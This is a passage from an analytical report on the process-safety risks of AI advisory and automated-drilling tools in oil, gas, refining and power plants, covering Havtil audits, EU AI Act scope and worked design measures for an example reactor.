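Suppliers did not always tell buyers which digital product they were supplying or when they had updated it, and sometimes nobody had documented the model version in use. This undermines any claim based on past performance. The earlier calculation required about 100 reactor-years without a dangerous error from the same version of the model, and a plant can't count those years if it doesn't know when its model changed.

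Lootz and colleagues also mention that many models are 70, 80 or 90 per cent accurate in testing. A tool that gave advice every hour and was right 90 per cent of the time would be wrong about 880 times a year. Most of those errors would presumably be harmless, but to stay within the 0.1 dangerous cases a year assumed for the example reactor, no more than one error in 8,800 could be both dangerous and accepted by the operator. Test accuracy does not measure that proportion, because it usually counts every error equally.

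These are judgements by experienced inspectors, and Lootz and colleagues do not count how many projects had each weakness. Because Havtil chooses its audits according to risk, the projects it sees may be worse than average. Lootz and colleagues also met developers who knew the hazards well and wanted to test their systems properly. Developers disagreed about assistants that use a language model to answer questions from company documents. Some thought highly of them, while others strongly opposed using them in high-risk work because a small change in wording could distort safety information.

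Havtil wrote in its annual report for 2025 that the industry was maturing in its use of AI, but that worker participation in AI projects was still often too weak.

### Two orders on automated drilling

Havtil's most specific findings concern automated drilling, in which software runs parts of the operation while the crew supervises. This software does more than advise, but like an advisory tool, it relies on the crew to notice trouble. In Havtil's *AI requires a holistic perspective*, Torleif Husebø, who has a key role in the agency's AI work, sees "only a small step" between software that optimises drilling and software that is critical to safety.

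The first case is Equinor's use of Novos, an automated drilling control system. Norwegian rules require companies to qualify new technology, which means testing it against criteria set beforehand to show that it meets safety requirements. In June 2022 Havtil ordered Equinor to draw up such criteria for Novos, which was then in use on five facilities. Havtil (2022) also told the company to take compensating measures until it had finished.

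More than three years later, Novos was in use on more rigs, but Equinor still rated it "ready for first use", the same rating as at the original audit. Havtil's *Order to Equinor* (2025) treats this as a serious breach of the regulations. The agency gave Equinor until 1 June 2026 to show that Novos met the requirements, and told it to do so before using the system on any more facilities.

The second case concerns another oil company, Vår Energi, which Havtil audited in December 2025. The company regarded Novos and a second system, DrillTronics, as proven because the industry had used them since 2017. It relied on the suppliers' assessments and on good experience elsewhere, and concluded that it did not need to qualify either system. Havtil objected in its audit report that Vår Energi had no process for qualifying technology and had made no assessment of its own. The company also could not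 explain how it would qualify several systems working together, beyond the usual checks at installation. Havtil's *Risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* (2026) records the order that followed on 5 February.

Vår Energi relied on the industry's experience with Novos, but Equinor, which had Novos on at least five facilities, had not completed the qualification needed to use that experience as evidence. This makes the argument from industry experience circular. If every buyer treats the other buyers' use as proof, a product can become "proven" without anyone having tested it against safety criteria.

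Vår Energi expected its crews to monitor the automation and step in when necessary. But in earlier audits, Havtil had found several situations in which automated drilling systems did not present information in a way that let people monitor and intervene effectively. The auditors at Vår Energi interviewed three senior staff and reviewed documents, so their report provides good evidence of the company's decisions but little evidence of what drillers do.

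### Advice in a refinery and a power company

Suppliers and owners describe their advisory tools much more favourably. TotalEnergies is trying out Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant on a delayed coking unit at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The unit heats heavy oil residue until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. The tool predicts problems, and the console operators decide how to respond.

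One task of Honeywell's AI tool at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur complex is to predict disturbances in the steam supply. According to Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies*, operators previously lacked the time to switch off less important equipment when problems arose. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports preliminary results in which the tool forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms. The companies say this helped reduce downtime and flaring, the burning-off of unwanted gas. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* covers the same pilot and attributes its description to Honeywell, so the three articles do not independently confirm one another.

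Twelve minutes could be very valuable in a control room, but five successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many events the tool missed and how many false warnings it gave. Even if it had missed none, its true detection rate could be as low as about 48 per cent. If it had given 45 false warnings, only one warning in ten would have been right, and operators might soon have stopped reacting.

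A tool that forecasts alarms also becomes harder to check when it helps operators prevent them. An alarm after a forecast shows that the forecast was right, but if the operator acts on the forecast and no alarm follows, either the action worked or there was never a problem. A company could check the tool's accuracy by running it for a while without showing its forecasts to anyone, then comparing them with what happened.

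The tool at Port Arthur also draws its data from the refinery's control systems, so it has the weakness of shared measurements described earlier.

The American power company Vistra uses a tool that recommends settings, much as the example reactor's tool does. It is meant to improve a plant's heat rate, the amount of fuel energy needed for each unit of electricity. McKinsey, the consultancy that built the tool, reports in *An AI power play* that operators receive recommendations every 30 minutes. McKinsey claims that acting on them helped the Martin Lake plant run more than 2 per cent more efficiently.

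McKinsey put the tool into service once its models were at least 99 per cent accurate and had passed real-world tests. This accuracy is well above the figures Lootz and colleagues mention, although they may not measure the same thing. A model can predict fuel consumption to within 1 per cent and still recommend a bad setting when the equipment is operating in conditions its training data did not cover. At one recommendation every half-hour, a plant receives about 17,500 a year, so even very rare errors would have many chances to occur.

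In McKinsey's *Rapid scaling*, a Vistra vice president recalls that operators given the tool's advice had to "learn to trust that it was right", and that they used it more once they had seen that it made sense and lowered the heat rate. McKinsey and Vistra also taught operators how the models worked and how to use the tool.

This is a manager's account and includes no acceptance rate, but it believably describes how trust grows. As in the automation experiments, the same trust could make operators less likely to question an occasional bad recommendation. After meeting with companies in 2023, Havtil raised the same concern, warning that people who supervise AI may lose attention as the work becomes routine, or may judge less well because the system presents its output as the truth.

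Some heat-rate tools have limits built in. Power Magazine describes one in which engineers set bounds, such as a maximum steam temperature and a minimum oxygen level for safe combustion, and the software filters or adjusts any recommendation that would break them. Such limits should remove the crudest errors, but they would have helped with the example reactor's fouled jacket only if someone had included a limit on the remaining cooling.

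Equinor's monitoring of rotating machinery gives a different kind of advice, mainly about which machines need attention. Equinor claims that the monitoring has made operations safer and more stable, with less risk of sudden shutdowns (Offshore, *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning*, 2026). The claim is plausible, and such a tool would reduce the number of disturbances operators have to handle, which counted in its favour in the break-even calculation.

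Offshore Engineer's *Equinor’s AI Drive Yields $130M in Savings as Digitalization Advances* (2026) reports the value of all Equinor's AI use in 2025, again as estimated by the company. Figures for money saved, fuel saved and minutes of warning are useful, but they do not show how often operators follow wrong advice or what they do at the next alarm.

### Why a clean record proves little

By mid-2025 nobody had reported an AI-related incident to Havtil, and Lootz and colleagues knew of no investigation of one in the petroleum industry worldwide. Bergh's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, a presentation to an international conference of offshore regulators, also listed no investigated incidents.

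The absence of reported incidents is little reassurance, because Havtil had no criteria for what companies should report as AI-related and had seen no systematic reporting within the companies. Healthcare and transport have reported incidents, including cases in which drivers relied too heavily on Tesla cars to drive themselves.

The AI's role in an incident could go unrecorded at several points. On the example reactor, the control system would log that the operator entered a new feed rate at 2:10 p.m. The recommendation appeared on a separate computer, and unless that computer kept its own record, the log would show only that a person chose a rate that was too high. An investigator might reasonably call this operator error. As the arguments over Three Mile Island showed, investigators can stop at that label even when there is much more to explain.

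The usual incident categories would not show whether software had advised anyone beforehand. Havtil began seven investigations in 2025, and its annual report describes the serious events in physical terms, such as a chemical exposure, a fall and a loss of well control. The agency also notes that operating companies name errors in estimating pore pressure, the pressure of fluids in the rock, as one of the most significant causes of well-control incidents. If a machine-learning model had produced one of those estimates, the incident would still fit that category, and nobody would need to mention AI.

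Even a well-investigated case might not reach other companies. Havtil's *Can artificial intelligence help improve learning from incidents* describes an industry workshop in October 2025 where participants said the most useful information is in companies' internal reports. Many companies are reluctant to share details for legal, competitive and security reasons, and the industry has no common way of classifying causes.

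The last difficulty is exposure, meaning how many tools have been in use and for how long. Let N be the total number of tool-years, and r the share of dangerous cases that someone notices, connects with the tool and reports. By the rule used earlier, zero reports are compatible with a rate of dangerous cases of up to about

3 ÷ (N × r) a year.

With 200 tool-years and perfect reporting, the limit would be 0.015 a year, half the break-even rate of 0.03 for the example reactor. If people reported only one case in ten, the limit would be 0.15 a year, five times the break-even rate. Judging by the accounts above, nobody has published the number of tool-years (N) or the share of cases reported (r) for Norway's petroleum industry, so the clean record does not yet set a useful limit.

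### Are the existing barriers catching the errors?

The record may well be clean because the plants are well protected, with operators rejecting some bad advice, alarms prompting them to correct more of it, and automatic trips dealing with the rest. Layers of protection exist for this purpose. In the earlier calculation, a plant with a good trip had a low accident rate even when advice misled the operator.

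National statistics are consistent with the reply. Havtil reports that its overall indicator of major-accident risk offshore has been stable since 2017, at a clearly lower level than before. The indicator has worsened over the past four years, but the change is within the range expected from chance.

However, such statistics could not reveal a modest effect. The Norwegian shelf had five significant oil and gas leaks in 2025. If AI advice raised a steady rate of five leaks a year to six, analysts would need about 40 years of data for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change.

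Accidents are even less informative. In the earlier example, a tool that misled the operator 0.1 times a year more than doubled the accident rate, from 0.0003 to 0.00065 a year, although it helped with other disturbances. Over a thousand reactor-years, the chance of having no accidents would be 74 per cent without the tool and 52 per cent with it.

If the barriers are catching the errors, they should be working harder, and that would be much easier to measure. On the same assumptions, disturbances that the operator failed to correct would reach the trip 0.03 times a year without the tool. With it, the figure would be

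0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.065 times a year.

Over a thousand reactor-years, this is 65 trips instead of 30, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Plants already record their trips, so a group of companies could test the reply by comparing trip rates before and after they introduced a tool, provided that little else had changed. They would also learn whether the tool was reducing trips.

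The reply also assumes that the barriers are in good order. Havtil's data show that the backlog of identified but unfinished repairs on Norwegian installations has grown over time, although it was stable in 2025. An earlier study for the agency found that a large backlog was associated with more unwanted incidents. In March 2026 Havtil audited Equinor's onshore control room for the Valemon field and found five breaches of the rules, which according to Offshore raised concerns about the reliability of monitoring. These findings don't concern AI, but the same barriers would have to stop an AI tool's errors.

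Companies may also start using AI to monitor the safety barriers. Lootz and colleagues quote the chief executive of a major operating company in Norway, who wanted this because AI could handle thousands of barriers at once, and who thought the biggest risk with AI was not using it. AI might monitor barriers better than people or fixed rules do, though DNV's warning about using such monitoring as a reason to test less would apply.

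The reply fails completely when the barriers cannot detect the danger, as with the hot spot in the example reactor. The trip would not activate, so comparing trip rates would show no difference either, and the plant's records might contain no sign of the danger before an accident.

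## Rules and design measures that keep detection independent

Trip counts and incident reports cannot reveal a danger that no instrument registers, so a plant has to address it in its design. Whether laws and standards require this for a tool that only advises depends on how they define their scope. Some apply only to software that is part of a control or safety system, while others apply to any software whose failure could hurt someone.

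### Rules that depend on what the software is part of

Under IEC 61511, the safety system is normally separate from the control system. According to the 61508 Association, separation makes a failure in one system less likely to affect the other, lets engineers change the control system freely, and makes the safety system easier to validate and to protect from cyberattack. It also reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are sound. The association describes several degrees of separation, from "air-gapped" systems with separate networks and controllers to a "common" design in which both systems run in one controller.

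The example reactor's tool is almost as separate as it could be by these criteria, but its advice could still lead an operator to dismiss the temperature alarm.

Norway's barrier rule is broader, requiring "sufficient independence between barriers" wherever a plant needs more than one. Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a letter the regulator sent to companies on 21 May, explains how its existing regulations apply to AI. It applies the independence requirement to AI included "as part of barrier functions" and to AI built into systems that must already be independent, such as emergency shutdown, but the feed-rate tool fits neither category.

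But the rule is wider than that explanation, because it covers people as well as equipment. If a company relies on the operator to respond to the temperature alarm, wrong advice that also weakens that response seems to be the kind of single fault that should not impair several barriers. This is probably the better reading of the rule, although Havtil does not state this explicitly in the letter.

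A technical report known as TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), comes closer to the problem of advice. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It also sorts uses of AI into levels:

- Level A: the AI is part of a safety function.
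- Level B: engineers use the AI to develop a safety function.
- Level C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- Level D: the AI cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have segregated it and limited its behaviour.

The feed-rate tool seems to belong at level C, because when the operator follows bad advice from it, the trip acts more often. An engineer who looked only at the wiring would miss this effect and put the tool at level D.

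Myklebust and colleagues describe TR 5469 as only informative, meaning that it imposes no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and it reports that voting on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. The guidance proposed in ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* would, like TR 5469, cover conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI.

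### Rules that depend on what the software can affect

In the same letter, Havtil writes that AI used as decision support can "directly and indirectly affect safety". Several of the regulations it cites plainly cover advice:

- The criteria for qualifying new technology must cover faults and accidents as well as normal operation and, for AI, should also cover how people work with it.
- Screens must show an AI system's limitations and uncertainties in a form that users easily understand.
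- Users must be able to monitor and control the process safely at all times, which requires enough competent staff.
- People who use AI systems need training and drills.
- Personnel must know which barriers exist and what each is for.

The duty to know the barriers is useful when a plant uses advisory tools. It means that if the plant depends on an operator to detect an unsafe state, the operator should know that no instrument will detect it.

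Havtil also expects companies to use DNV's report in their risk management, which gives Markussen and colleagues' argument some official support. When companies don't know enough about a solution's effects, the regulations require them to choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty.

Britain's law is equally broad. HSE requires a risk assessment for "uses of AI which impact on workplace health and safety", and measures to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This duty applies even if a company's tool only gives advice. HSE's statement of these requirements, which HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) dates to January 2026, does not mention alarms or the independence of barriers, so the people assessing the risk have to identify this problem themselves.

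A later version of the statement promises new guidance in 2026/27 and describes research on "cognitive offloading", in which people leave some of their thinking to a machine. As part of that research, HSE (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals in March to report how they use AI in safety-related decisions.

The most practical guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security agencies. The nine agencies come from seven countries, including Australia and Britain. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance covers tools that support operators' decisions, and warns that people who rely too heavily on AI may miss critical safety information when the AI misses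 it.

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They do not say whether this applies to AI that advises the person making the decision.

### The EU AI Act's two tests

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether industrial software is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". The EU's amended definition of that term entered into force on 27 July 2026.

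The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text, which defines software as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. The law excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation" and similar purposes, unless their failure "would endanger health and safety".

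The feed-rate tool fails the test of purpose because its supplier designed it to increase production. The test of consequences is harder to apply because wrong advice can lead to a runaway reaction only if an operator enters it and the other protections fail. Neither the alarm nor the trip can respond to the hot spot, so in that case a supplier would have a weak argument that the tool itself endangers nobody.

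The recital, or explanatory introduction, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) favours the supplier. It emphasises the supplier's definition of the intended purpose and says that user assistance and performance optimisation alone are not safety functions. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives more weight to consequences. In its summary, assistance and optimisation tools are exempt from the high-risk duties only if their failure poses no health or safety risk.

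The law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts software that optimises energy use, whose failure only reduces efficiency, with software that detects overheating and triggers a shutdown. The feed-rate tool falls between the two. Under the wording of the articles, it should probably count as a safety component, but a supplier has an incentive to call it an optimiser.

Even a system that is a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product covered by certain EU product laws or falls within a listed use. The list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which could cover a tool in a power station. Chemical production is not on the list, so the reactor's tool would have to qualify through product law. The EU now leaves machinery to a separate regulation.

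The duties for listed uses begin on 2 December 2027, and those for safety components of products begin on 2 August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* also gives the August 2028 date for the new exclusion. Until then, a European plant owner must rely mainly on ordinary safety law and its own engineering.

### Nine measures on the example reactor

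The table applies nine design measures to the reactor's two failures. In the first, a fouled jacket leaves too little cooling for the recommended feed rate. In the second, feed collects and heats up in a badly mixed corner.

| Measure | Fouled jacket | Hot spot |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trips on everything that bounds safe operation | Caught at 100 °C | Caught only by a thermometer in the corner or a suitable feed limit |
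| Alarms computed outside the AI system | Caught, possibly before the advice | Missed by the present alarms |
| Fixed limits on the advice | Caught by a limit on remaining cooling | Caught by a limit based on mixing tests |
| Comparison with a non-AI model | Caught | Caught only with very accurate instruments, perhaps too late |
| Warning of unfamiliar inputs | Missed | Missed |
| Signal that the alarm system is alive | No help | No help |
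| Second person who has not seen the advice | Probably caught | Missed |
| Logging of advice | Explained afterwards | Perhaps explained afterwards |
| Training with injected faults | More likely to be caught | Little help |

#### Trips on everything that bounds safe operation

A trip is the strongest of these measures because it acts regardless of what the operator believes. Choosing what it should measure is difficult, and the reactor's current trip measures only well-mixed liquid.

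A trip thermometer in the corner would change the result. In the extreme case considered earlier, the corner warms by 48 °C an hour, or 0.8 °C a minute. Starting from 80 °C, it passes 90 °C after about 12 minutes and 100 °C after 25. A trip set at 100 °C would then stop the feed, although liquid already in the corner could keep reacting for a while.

Engineers often install three sensors and require two of them to agree before a trip acts, so that one faulty sensor cannot shut down the plant. On this reactor, such voting could block a necessary trip if one thermometer were in the corner and two were in the well-mixed liquid, because the two in the liquid would outvote the only correct reading. The plant would therefore have to put all three thermometers in the corner.

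A plant can't have thermometers everywhere, so this measure depends on knowing where a hot spot might form. A trip on high feed flow depends less on that knowledge. If mixing tests had shown an even temperature at up to 110 per cent of the normal feed rate, a trip just above that rate would have protected against the hot spot without measuring it.

#### Alarms computed outside the AI system

The reactor's temperature alarm is already separate. But the alarm suggested earlier, set at 85 per cent on the cooling-water valve, would have warned the operator of the fouling before there was any AI advice to defend.

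Separate calculation protects against a fault in the AI system, but not against a missing measurement. In the hot-spot case, the valve is slightly less open than it should be, so this alarm does not sound either. Extra alarms can also produce more false alarms, which CISA and its partners warn distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

#### Fixed limits on the advice

Myklebust and colleagues show an arrangement adapted from TR 5469 in which a separate supervisor compares the AI's outputs with a safe range. If an output falls outside that range, the supervisor can restrict the output or switch to a simpler backup. A report on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, also describes monitors that limit AI systems.

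When operators use an advisory tool, the control system needs the same check where they enter the setpoint. If it rejects any feed rate above 110 per cent of normal, it blocks an excessive rate whether the tool recommended it or the operator chose it. At Moerdijk, an operator raised the heating rate by hand, so a check inside an advisory tool would not have stopped the change.

The hot spot shows why the basis for a limit matters. A limit based on total cooling would have allowed the higher rate, because 500 kilowatts is well below the clean jacket's 600. A limit based on mixing tests would have ruled it out. With the fouled jacket, ten per cent more feed would be within the mixing limit but exceed the cooling limit, because it would release 440 kilowatts and the jacket can remove only 420.

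A limit on the size of each change helps with fouling in a different way. Suppose the control system allows at most 5 per cent more feed an hour. The first step uses up the remaining cooling, and the second raises the heat to 441 kilowatts. Under the earlier simplifying assumptions, the tank would then settle at

20 + 441 ÷ 7 = 83 °C.

The operator would see that the controller could no longer hold 80 °C while the tank was still well below the alarm limit. In the hot-spot case, small steps would give the operator more time but no new evidence.

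#### Comparison with a non-AI model

A simple physical model can check the cooling. At 400 kilowatts, a clean jacket holds the tank at 80 °C with water at an average of

80 − 400 ÷ 10 = 40 °C.

With the fouled jacket, the water has to average about 23 °C. Ordinary measurement error would not explain a 17-degree difference, so the model would reveal the fouling long before the new feed arrived.

A check can be independent of the AI's software and still rely on the AI's mistaken assumption. A check based on the same model would pass the advice that causes the hot spot, because the model treats the tank as evenly mixed and so calculates that there is plenty of cooling.

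After the change, the model could compare the heat the feed should release with the heat the water carries away. The difference is 4 per cent. Suppose the comparison has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 per cent for each hourly average. An alarm set at 4 per cent would then sound falsely in about 9 per cent of hours, or about twice a day, and would have only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the hot spot in any given hour.

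Averaging over five hours would nearly eliminate the false alarms if the errors in different hours were unrelated, but that is too long to wait because the corner passes 100 °C in 25 minutes. With instruments three times as accurate, an alarm set at 3 per cent would give about one false alarm a month and catch the hot spot in 84 per cent of hourly checks. Even then, the corner could reach 128 °C by the end of the first hour.

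#### Warning of unfamiliar inputs

A check on the tool's inputs catches a new type of feed, a missing signal or a changed sensor. It should test combinations as well as single values, since rich feed and warm cooling water may each be common but never have occurred together. The check would miss both the fouled jacket and the hot spot, for the reason explained earlier.

Comparing the recommended rate with past rates would help if the plant had never run that fast. If it had run that fast without a hot spot, something else must have changed, perhaps the stirrer, and the tool has no data on that.

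CISA and its partners advise owners to compare the number of false warnings with the number of real ones. Suppose that 10 of the year's 8,760 recommendations are based on unfamiliar conditions, and that the check flags all of them as well as 1 per cent of the others. The check would give about 98 warnings, only about one in ten of them real, and operators might soon learn to dismiss the warnings.

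#### A signal that the alarm system is alive

A heartbeat is a harmless test alarm that the plant sends through the alarm system at fixed intervals. A separate device sounds if the test alarm does not arrive. At FirstEnergy, a heartbeat every five minutes could have revealed the alarm system's failure by about 2:19 p.m., some 45 minutes before the first major line disconnected.

A test alarm has to travel the whole route to the operator's screen. FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed the alarm program running when it was producing no alarms. If a plant uses an AI filter, the test alarm should pass through the filter too.

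A heartbeat signal that starts after the sensor cannot reveal a stuck gauge like the one at Buncefield. In the hot-spot case, it would correctly show that the alarms were working, which might even reassure the operator.

#### A second person who has not seen the advice

In Skitka's experiment and at Marshall, the second person relied on the same software as the first. The check would be more independent if a colleague worked out the remaining cooling from the plant's own readings and wrote down a safe feed rate before seeing the tool's figure. Nobody appears to have tested this in a control room with AI advice.

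The colleague would have a good chance of noticing the open valve on the fouled reactor, but in the hot-spot case the same three thermometers would mislead both people.

Checking every hourly recommendation at five minutes each would take 730 hours a year, roughly two-fifths of a full-time job. A plant could instead check only changes above 5 or 10 per cent. CISA and its partners suggest putting AI recommendations through the procedure a plant already uses to approve changes. That would suit large changes but would probably be too slow for hourly ones.

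#### Logging of advice

A log lets investigators distinguish an operator's own decision from one the tool suggested, though it prevents nothing by itself. CISA and its partners recommend recording inputs, outputs and times under an identity that distinguishes the AI from human users. Havtil expects companies to record AI-informed decisions in a form they can follow up.

For a feed-rate tool, the log should also contain the model version, the rate the operator entered and the response to the next alarm. Companies could then begin to estimate how often operators follow dangerous advice and how often they miss the alarm afterwards, the two numbers missing from the break-even calculation. The time between recommendation and entry would help show whether operators check the advice, since they could hardly be doing so if they routinely accepted it within two seconds.

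Investigators could use a log of the hot-spot case to trace the higher rate to the tool, but they would need other evidence to find the cause because the log would not show the hot spot.

#### Training with injected faults

Training has the best experimental support among the measures that rely on people. The AutoCAMS results suggest that practice with one kind of failure does not protect people against another, so operators should practise with both wrong advice and missing alarms, ideally on a simulator.

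Drills could also teach operators to use evidence from outside the control system. CISA and its partners mention vibration sensors, voltage readings and people's own senses as ways to check what AI reports. At a plant that has run for years, an experienced field operator may well notice when one side of a tank feels hotter than usual.

If a simulator's designers assumed perfect mixing in the tank, the simulator cannot produce a hot spot, and trainees will learn that a steady 80 °C means the tank is safe.

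### What would have caught the hot spot

A trip thermometer in the corner or a feed limit based on mixing tests would have worked in time. Both use fairly ordinary equipment, but someone would have had to ask beforehand whether the tank was well mixed at the higher rate. If nobody asks that question, adding people, alarms or AI monitoring around the existing thermometers does little.

The best time to assess detection is before the plant installs the tool, because an optimiser may lead operators into conditions they would otherwise have avoided. Risk assessors could check whether the existing instruments can detect trouble at both the highest and lowest values the tool may recommend. They do not need to know how the model works to do this.

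### Needless shutdowns, extra alarms and lost production

An extra trip can shut down a healthy plant. If one thermometer causes a false shutdown once in 20 years, ten such thermometers, each able to trip the plant alone, would cause one every two years.

Restarts are also dangerous, as the accident at Moerdijk shows. If one restart in 1,000 led to a serious accident, the false trips from one thermometer would cause

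0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 accidents a year,

or one in 20,000 years. The thermometer is worth having only if it prevents more accidents than that. For the hot spot it easily does. Under the earlier assumption of 0.1 dangerous cases a year, a trip that fails once in a hundred demands would cut accidents from 0.1 a year to 0.001. For a remote danger that the relief valve can handle, an extra trip might make the plant less safe.

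Limits on the advice reduce the profit an owner can make from the tool. Suppose the tool raises production by 2 per cent, and a tenth of that gain comes from feed rates above 110 per cent of normal. The limit would then reduce the gain to 1.8 per cent. If most of the gain came from high rates, the owner would lose most of the reason for buying the tool and would be under pressure to relax the limit.

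The safest way to recover that production is to test whether a higher limit is justified. Engineers could fit temporary thermometers in the corners, raise the feed in small steps under close supervision, and stop at the first sign of uneven heating. If the temperature stayed even at 120 per cent, the plant could raise the limit as far as the cooling allowed. If a hot spot appeared during the test, the engineers would already be watching for it.
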